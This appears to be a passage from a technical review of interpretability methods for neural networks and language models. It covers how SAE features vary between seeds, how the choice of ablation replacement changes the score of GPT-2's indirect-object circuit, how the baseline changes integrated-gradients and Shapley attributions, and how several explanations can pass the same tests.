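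Architecture also affects how interpretable neurons are in language models. A 2022 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported that changing the nonlinear function raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognizable meaning from 35 to 60 per cent, with no loss of performance. It warned that the new function might have hidden other features by shrinking them before a later normalization step restored their size. More neurons can therefore be easy to interpret even though part of the computation has become harder to see.

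Researchers still disagree about where superposition occurs. Turner and colleagues, who trained the one-layer model in the earlier section on direct logit attribution, start from the view that each neuron contributes to different features in different contexts and therefore needs to be split. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, learned features would still be useful for the stream, but neurons would already be suitable units for MLP layers.

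### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, but Paulo and Belrose later found much less agreement with larger SAEs. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

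Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so such a description doesn't show that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

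The overlap was also higher for SAEs that penalize activation size than for TopK SAEs, and it fell as the dictionary grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not list the features the model "truly" uses.

A separate problem is that the features depend on dictionary size. A feature in a small SAE may correspond to several more specific features in a larger one, and a second SAE trained on the first one's features can split them further. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are therefore not canonical units. A circuit may have one punctuation feature with a small dictionary and five with a large one, and neither number can be called correct on the basis of training.

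SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features and still perform equally well. Suppose activations point equally often in every direction of a plane. One SAE learns features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns them at 60°, 180° and 300°. By symmetry, both do equally well on average. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. Reconstructing the activation (1, 0) takes one feature from the first dictionary but two from the second, so the size of a circuit can also depend on the seed.

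Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7. On average, a feature of one SAE reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others, though most features reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model.

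The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of removing each kind, taking out four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

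The individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, but they occupied a similar space. That space's effective dimension was about 59 to 65 per cent of the stream's, and two spaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE, which worked almost as well on another.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This dictionary depends less on the seed, but someone still has to choose its size.

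Using neurons avoids both choices, because they come with the model. Training the model again from another seed could produce different neurons, but two researchers who trace a circuit of neurons in the same released model start from the same list of parts. Two researchers who use separately trained SAEs can compare the spaces their features span. In the example of the plane, they would disagree about which features a behaviour uses, but ablating the whole plane would give both the same result.

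## Choosing what replaces a removed component

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it, and they must choose what to put in place of the removed components. This choice can change both the circuit's score and the list of components in it, so two researchers can agree on the circuit's units and still disagree about how well it explains a behaviour.

The best-studied example is the GPT-2 small circuit from the earlier discussion of self-repair. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of cases, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

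### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each prompt, they made another from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. Then, using a method they call path patching, they ran the model on the original prompt but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on the three-name prompt.

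Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head number, counting from zero) lowered the lead sharply. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Applying the same method to their queries identified four "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, "John". These heads depend on duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Two "negative name movers", 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight backups that take over when the name movers are removed.

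To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept these heads' outputs at the token positions where each contributes to the circuit, left the MLP layers in place, and replaced all other head outputs with their averages over three-name prompts. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness, here the share of the lead it preserves, was 87 per cent.

### What each replacement removes

Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed bias. Even moving a value bias out of a head, as TransformerLens does, changes what zero ablation removes.

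Suppose a head outputs 11 when the right name comes first and 9 when it comes second, and the right name comes first in three quarters of prompts. Later layers subtract 10 and multiply by 3. The result, 3 or −3, is the first name's logit minus the second's, so the right name always has the higher logit. The table gives the average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right name's probability when only the two names are possible outputs.

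| Replacement | Value that later layers receive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9, correct for the prompt | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | 22.5 |
| Output on another random prompt | 11 or 9, wrong on 37.5 per cent of prompts | 1.17 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 0.58 |
| Constant with the lowest loss | 10.37 | 0.56 |

All four replacements delete the same information. Zero does by far the most damage because it counts as overwhelming evidence for the second name in later layers, although the head never writes anything close to zero. Resampling uses values that the head does write, but they often conflict with the rest of the prompt. The head never writes 10.5 either, but that value happens to lie between the two it does write and does little damage.

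Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

where M(x) is the full model's prediction, M_a(x) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do better on average. A random replacement's loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds these constants by starting from the mean and adjusting it for up to 1,000 training steps.

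"Resampling" can mean taking the replacement from an unrelated prompt, as in the table, or from a matched prompt that differs only in its names, as in path patching. A matched prompt keeps the grammar and the position of each word, so the replacement conflicts less with the rest of the run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" among several names for activation patching, so you can't always tell from a method's name which prompt supplied the replacement.

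Li and Janson compared these methods on single attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 per cent | 0.590 |
| Random resampling | 17.7 per cent | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0 per cent | 0.825 |
| Matched resampling | 88.9 per cent | 1 |
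| Optimal constant | 100 per cent | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation therefore measured about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. The correlation of 0.590 shows that the two methods also rank components differently, which would not happen if zero ablation exaggerated the damage by the same factor for every component.

Li and Janson concede that the optimal constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, though they doubt that a model has many such unused mechanisms. The backup heads in this same circuit are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

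The four methods measure different things. Zero ablation tests the effect of everything a head writes, while mean ablation tests only the part that varies across the reference prompts. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt. Optimal ablation estimates how well the rest of the model could perform without any information from the head about the current prompt.

### Faithfulness from below zero to above 100 per cent

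In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Switching from mean ablation to matched resampling lowered the faithfulness score, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of only at positions outside the circuit. Ablating individual connections between components, instead of replacing a component's whole output, raised the score. Scores ranged from below 0 per cent, where the circuit favours the wrong name, to above 100 per cent, where it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The combination of test settings that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 per cent.

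The score also rose steadily when the mean was taken over more prompts than the roughly seven per template that Wang and colleagues had used. This fits with the lower scores from resampling, which is the same as averaging over a single prompt.

The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 89 per cent, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half of them spanning up to 50 percentage points.

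Li and Janson found that the replacement also affects how the circuit compares with other circuits. With mean ablation or either kind of resampling, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent less loss than the one Wang and colleagues had built by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit came from a detailed study of the model. But if we trust optimal ablation because the hand-built circuit is good, we can't also use that circuit's score under optimal ablation as independent evidence that it is good.

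The replacement can determine which connections belong in a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the connection unless zero ablation is used, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had searched for this circuit by resampling but compared their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, and all three of their search algorithms appeared to fail. All three could perfectly recover the correct circuit for resampling once they scored connections instead of whole components.

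Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. They advise researchers to use zero ablation if they want the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take that behaviour for granted. The distinction is useful, but zero ablation is still a poor way to study that mechanism, because much of the damage it causes may come from spoofing.

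### Restoring heads one at a time

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction. They corrupted the prompt, either by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer, or by adding random noise to that word's embedding. They then restored the original output of one head at a time and counted the head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

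| Corruption and output measure | Name movers found (of 3) | S-inhibition heads found (of 4) | Negative name movers found (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name, probability | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changed name, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 |

With noise, head 0.10, which helps to detect the repeated name, also had a negative effect. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to noise pushing the model into states that never occur in training. Name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", but with noise they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring all four S-inhibition heads recovered only 49 per cent of the lost lead after noise, compared with 104 per cent after the name change.

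Most of these tests missed name movers because they corrupted the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three. Corrupting the repeated name shows where the model works out which name to choose, while corrupting the original names shows where it handles the names themselves.

### Logit, logit difference or probability

The output measure also determines which heads get credit. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the full model gives logits of 4 to "Mary", 1 to "John" and 3 to "the". The table shows how much removing a head lowers each measure.

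| What the head adds | Logit of "Mary" | Lead over "John" | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to both names | 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 2 to "Mary" only | 2 | 2 | 0.46 |
| −2 to "John" only | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |

The first head changes no prediction, so its credit is purely a convention. The second head makes a name more likely than "the", so it belongs in the circuit only if the task includes predicting that a name comes next. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it excludes such heads. Mean ablation also excludes them, because it preserves a constant boost to all names.

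Probability can also miss harmful heads when it starts near zero, which explains the missing head in the earlier table. After the name change, the original answer's probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection, although using the logit difference did detect this head. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and using it detected neither negative name mover.

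GPT-2 small's score on the task also depends on the measure. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but the right name's average probability is only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name is more likely than every other token.

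### Two tests from 2026

Recent evidence suggests that some conclusions depend less on the replacement than these results might suggest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They removed each task's circuit by zero ablation and measured how far accuracy fell on that task and on the others. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers typically hurt other tasks about as much as its own, while the damage from removing a circuit of neurons was much more specific to its own task.

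They then repeated the tests with mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. The table shows how many more percentage points accuracy fell when they removed a task's own circuit instead of another task's. They chose the components with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients.

| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
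|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' results, because Li and Subramani kept each circuit's components the same and removed them, whereas a faithfulness test removes everything else, which is usually a much larger part of the model. They also did not check whether a different replacement would have changed which components they chose. The selection method did matter, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

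van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show why a replacement needs its own test. They studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula to fit them. Before looking for a circuit, they replaced every component they planned to search and checked whether the model could still produce the right operator. If it can, the replacement hasn't removed the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

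| Source of the replacement | Sine still in the top three | Sine circuit | Logarithm still in the top three | Logarithm circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 1,000 formulas | 0 per cent | 57 components | 12 per cent | 50 components |
| Average over versions with other operators | 24 per cent | 63 components | 54 per cent | 84 components |
| Version with a related operator | 70 per cent | 69 components | 33 per cent | 70 components |

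The swap replaced sine with a related operator, cosine, and the logarithm with the exponential. Sine may have survived the swap so often because cosine is a shifted sine curve, so the replacement still describes a wave. Matched resampling works well for names in a sentence, but it can fail when the matched input is too similar to the original.

These circuits had to preserve accuracy. When van Breda and Acar scored them by logits instead, the logarithm circuit in the middle row shrank from 84 components to 47. They recommend mean ablation scored by accuracy, but replacing components with their means doesn't always remove the behaviour either. For addition, mean ablation gave a circuit with no components, probably because the model defaults to its most common operators when it has no information.

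### Which findings about the indirect-object circuit hold up

The best-supported claim is that GPT-2 small relies on detecting which name appears twice, because researchers can test it without replacing any component. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names were repeated. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause.

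The evidence that name movers copy names doesn't depend on a replacement either. Wang and colleagues applied each head's value and output matrices to the vectors for names and converted the result into logits. For name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This shows what the heads do with a name they attend to, but not how much the model's output depends on them.

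The evidence for the roles of the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers comes from interventions, but it holds across several versions of them. With every combination in their comparison, Zhang and Nanda detected at least two of the four S-inhibition heads and at least one negative name mover. All the heads they detected were already in the circuit, so their choices mostly affected which members they missed, except that head 0.10 had the wrong sign under noise.

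Neither the figure of 87 per cent nor the exact list of 26 heads is reliable. The list has problems even with the original replacement. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the circuit's lead up to 3.09 away from the model's. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though it left out heads that directly affect the output.

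## Choosing the baseline when credit goes to input features

Researchers also need a reference value, usually called a baseline, when they attribute a prediction to parts of the model's input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. Like the replacement for an ablated component, the baseline can determine which parts get the credit.

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature needs no baseline, but it can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their method is integrated gradients, which other researchers later adapted for choosing circuits. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x' to the input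 x:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i') ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The credits add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x')

Take f = x_1·x_2 at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The integral gives

IG_1 = (x_1 − x_1')(x_2 + x_2')/2 and IG_2 = (x_2 − x_2')(x_1 + x_1')/2

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit for x_1 | Credit for x_2 |
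|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The total is 6 for all three baselines, so completeness doesn't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, and all three meet that condition. They also want the baseline to represent a complete absence of signal, as a black image does in object recognition. It isn't obvious which baseline would do that for a product of two numbers.

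### Same function, same credits

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that an attribution method must give identical credits for any two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement because it uses only gradients with respect to the input, which stayed the same when Kim rescaled the weights.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) don't satisfy it. They pass credit back through the network one layer at a time, using ratios of finite changes in place of gradients, and the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks built from rectifiers, written ReLU:

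f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The values inside the outer rectifiers of f and g differ only when x_1 is below 1, where both networks output zero, so the networks are equivalent. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x_1 a credit of 1.5 and x_2 a credit of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same credits for f but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the value inside the outer rectifier rises by 2 while the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions. In g, both rise by 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions unchanged.

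Even the order in which a network multiplies its inputs can change their credits. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers x_1·x_2·x_3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Deep SHAP, another layer-by-layer method, gives x_1, x_2 and x_3 credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x_1 and x_2 first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x_2 and x_3 first.

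Implementation invariance rules out this kind of disagreement, but only between networks compared using the same baseline. All three rows of the table above come from a method that satisfies it.

### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when the encoding of the input changes. They added a constant vector m to every image and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate:

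x' = x + m and b' = b − wᵀm

Each first-layer neuron then computes wᵀx + wᵀm + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b, as before. In the main experiment, a network that classifies handwritten digits received pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. All predictions stayed the same, but some attributions changed. The table also covers a second experiment, in which m was a picture of a checkered box.

| Method | Same number added to every pixel | Checkered pattern added |
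|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value | Unchanged | Changes |
| LRP | Changes | Changes |
| PatternAttribution | Unchanged | Unchanged |

PatternAttribution takes its reference point from how the inputs vary together with a neuron's output, and adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change how they vary together. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Someone looking at an image would notice the cat, but the researchers point out that a similar distortion in audio or text could easily go unnoticed.

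This rewrite resembles folding LayerNorm's bias into the next layer, since both move a constant between a signal and the bias of the layer that receives it. It also resembles moving an attention head's value bias, which changes the effect of zero ablation but not of mean ablation. In each case, the rewrite changes what zero represents, while a reference value computed from the data shifts by the same constant as the signal.

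For the digits, a baseline of zeros is a black image in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding. In the product example, subtracting 1 from both features turns the input into (1, 2) and the model into (z_1 + 1)(z_2 + 1). The output is still 6. But a baseline of zeros now corresponds to the original (1, 1), so the credits change from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3.

Integrated gradients gives the original credits after any such shift if one also adds m to the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi include this in a requirement they propose. For example, a temperature feature should get the same credit in Celsius and Fahrenheit if the baseline is converted along with the input. The problem that Kindermans and colleagues found therefore comes from defining the baseline as a number, such as zero, instead of as a particular image.

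### What counts as a missing feature

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to share credit. To compute it, one adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. It is provably the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what the model outputs when some features are missing, and that different decisions give very different credits.

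A missing feature can be given its value in a baseline, or the model's output can be averaged over the training examples that match the features already present. The second method can give credit to a feature the model ignores, while the first gives such a feature none. Suppose the model is f = y², the input is x = 5 and y = 5, and almost all the training examples are equally divided between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The average output is about 2.5. The only example with x = 5 also has y = 5, so knowing the value of either feature raises the average to 25, and x and y each get a credit of 11.25 under the second method.

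Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of the ten available features. Averaging over matching examples gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value, all ten features got equal credit.

The credits depend on the method as well as the baseline. For (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 180 to x_1 and 36 to x_2, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance.

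### Baselines for images

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined the usual choices for images. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, because integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x_i', which is zero for black pixels. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. In their medical analogy, a patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

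Each alternative has a drawback. The image furthest from the original has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information. Using a blurred copy gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, although averaging over many noise images reduces this effect.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels with the most credit and measuring how far the correct class's logit fell. Baselines drawn from random noise or from the training images did better than most, but the researchers did not name a best baseline. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the result depends partly on whether the test and the explanation represent missing pixels in the same way.

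### Baselines for language models

A word has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of zeros for text, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), this works poorly in large language models. In one example, early tokens got so much credit that they obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. The path from zero passes through shrunken embeddings that never occurred in training, and the gradients there are large. Normalization may be partly responsible. RMSNorm gives the same output for αx as for x, so its gradient at αx is 1/α times its gradient at x.

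The choice of baseline varies widely between papers. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, uses the embedding of a single space. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a software library's default baseline for integrated gradients, and for a related method it replaces every token with token 0 in the vocabulary.

A mask token is a better-motivated baseline for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such a model learns to treat the mask as an absence of information, and that ordinary models, which predict one token after another, have no equivalent. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses mask tokens in large language models, arguing that they don't create unnatural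 inputs. That claim is doubtful for any model trained without masked words.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison explicit. It keeps the model's response fixed, replaces the context tokens being credited with end-of-sequence tokens, and measures how much the response's log-probability changes. It then divides this change among the tokens, giving negative credit to those that made the response less likely. In tests with facts hidden in long distracting texts, its top-ranked tokens recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than those chosen by an earlier method, FlashTrace.

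DeltaTrace's exact shares can still depend on how the network is written. Like DeepLIFT, it passes finite changes back one operation at a time. When two factors of a product change together, it splits the joint effect equally between them. For x_1·x_2·x_3, this rule gives the same credits as Deep SHAP, so the credits again depend on the order of multiplication.

Some conclusions hold up under several baselines. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) measures how far a model that answers questions about images relies on the text alone. Its main method removes the image by stopping the model from attending to the image tokens. Other ways of removing the image ranked 100 examples in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with the main method. The main method also came closest to the answers the model gives when it receives only text. Few other attribution problems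 allow such a direct check, because a model usually can't run with half of its features missing.

### An impossibility result

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can do no better at this than random guessing.

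The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. The features must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as networks of rectifiers can.

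For example, two models might each take a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 4 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 2 at x = 2 and keeps falling. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method gives x a credit of 2 in both. But a small increase in x from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's.

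The theorem covers the worst case among all models in the class, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output is sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

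They recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model, which can take many runs. For a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90 per cent of cases where a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent.

### The baseline as part of the question

One reply is that a baseline is part of the question an explanation answers. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) retells the story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed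 anything.

On this view, the three rows for f = x_1·x_2 are answers to different questions, so they don't conflict. Models A and B also fit this view. In both, a credit of 2 correctly describes the change from 0 to 2, but using it to describe small changes near 2 is a mistake.

However, the contrast has to specify an input. "Why 6 rather than 0?" is still ambiguous because all three baselines give an output of 0. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that every explanation needs a stated baseline, just as a speed needs a reference point. They recommend zeros for images because pixel values start from zero, but the experiments with shifted inputs show that the starting value depends on the encoding.

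Even a fully specified contrast may not determine the credits, as the shares of 180 and 36 or 170 and 46 show. It does determine them when the baseline differs from the input in only one feature. Relative to (0, 3), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give x_1 the full credit of 6, because x_2 is the same in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a similar choice for a rejected loan applicant: a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit.

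When no single contrast stands out, they suggest averaging the credits over many baselines. Baselines drawn from the training data move with any shift of the input, so the average passes Kindermans and colleagues' test. Averaging also reduces the blind spot for a single colour. But the distribution of baselines still has to be chosen, and that choice affects the credits. Weighting the three baselines for f equally gives x_1 a credit of 3.5 and x_2 a credit of 2.5, which makes x_1 look more important. Giving (1, 0) half the weight and the others a quarter each gives both inputs a credit of 3.

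Averaging over baselines can still leave blind spots. In a linear model, it is the same as using the average input as the baseline, so a feature at its average value gets no credit. For images, *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) reports that averaging over training images often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. An average over training data can explain why a prediction differs from the typical one, but a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a more specific comparison.

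## Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when researchers agree on the units, the replacement values and the baseline, more than one explanation can pass their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by training networks small enough that they could list and test a large share of the possible explanations.

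### Two strategies and their tests

An explanation, in their sense, consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. In one strategy, the researcher first finds a circuit that gives the same outputs as the full network, then works out what its parts compute. The circuit's score is its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's. The interpretation of its parts must be consistent, meaning that the value assigned to each neuron must follow from the values assigned to the neurons that feed it.

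The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Its test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which compares the network's output with the algorithm's when both receive the same swap of intermediate values. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes P ("at least one input is 1") and Q ("the inputs are not both 1"), and outputs 1 only if both are 1. On the input (1, 1), Q is 0, so the output is 0. If we replace Q with 1, its value on (0, 1), the output becomes 1.

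To test whether a neuron holds Q, one runs the network on (1, 1), replaces the neuron's activation with its value on (0, 1), and checks whether the output also becomes 1. The IIA is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

### One XOR network, 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR.

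| What varied | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Error of zero | 85 circuits |
| Reading of a circuit | Consistency | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two algorithms tried |
| Location of an algorithm | IIA of 1 | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

The circuits and their readings make 45,543 explanations, and the located algorithms add 159.

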